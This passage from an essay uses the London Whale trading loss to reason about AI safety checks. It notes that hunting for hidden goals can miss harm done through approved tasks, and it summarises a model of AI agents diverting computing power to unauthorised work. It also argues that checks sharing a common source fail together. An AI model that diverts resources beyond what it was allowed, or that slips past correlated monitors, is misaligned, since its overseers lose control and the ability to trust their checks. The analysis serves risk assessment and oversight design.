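The London Whale shows that an agent can do great harm through a task its principal approved, even in a well-staffed organisation that is receiving warnings. An audit for unauthorised trades would have found nothing wrong at the CIO. Similarly, a developer who searches an AI system for hidden goals could find none even if the system's assigned task is causing harm.

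The London Whale case can't show how often trading units with conflicting orders and disputed risk measures end in disaster. That would require knowing how many units have operated under those conditions. If there were 50, one disaster would be a rate of 2 per cent, and if there were 5,000, it would be 0.02 per cent. Nobody has counted them, and the number of disasters depends on how one defines a disaster. A rate for banks would also not carry over to AI systems, which are faster, share their faults across copies, and get their goals from training.

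Economic models have not filled the gap. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, models AI agents that divert computing power from their assigned work to an unauthorised task, which raises the risk of a loss to everyone. With plausible numbers, the model predicts fairly little diversion for now, but Pinter got those numbers by asking AI models for them, which suggests how little data there is. The model also defines misalignment as unauthorised use, so a system that did harm while using all of its computing power on the work its owners intended would count as perfectly aligned.

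The case is more useful for deciding how to combine the parts of an estimate. Suppose a developer has four safety checks, each of which would miss a dangerous system one time in ten. If the checks fail independently, all four will miss it one time in 10,000. JPMorgan's checks were not independent, because the VaR model, the daily marks and the loss forecasts all came from the CIO. People elsewhere in the bank who relied on them were relying on the same few employees. If there is a 5 per cent chance that a common cause like this defeats all four checks, the chance of missing the danger is about one in 20, roughly 500 times higher than if the checks were independent. The London Whale gives no reason to choose 5 per cent over 1 per cent. But even at 1 per cent, the common cause would account for nearly all of the risk, and a fifth check that depended on the same source would barely reduce it.
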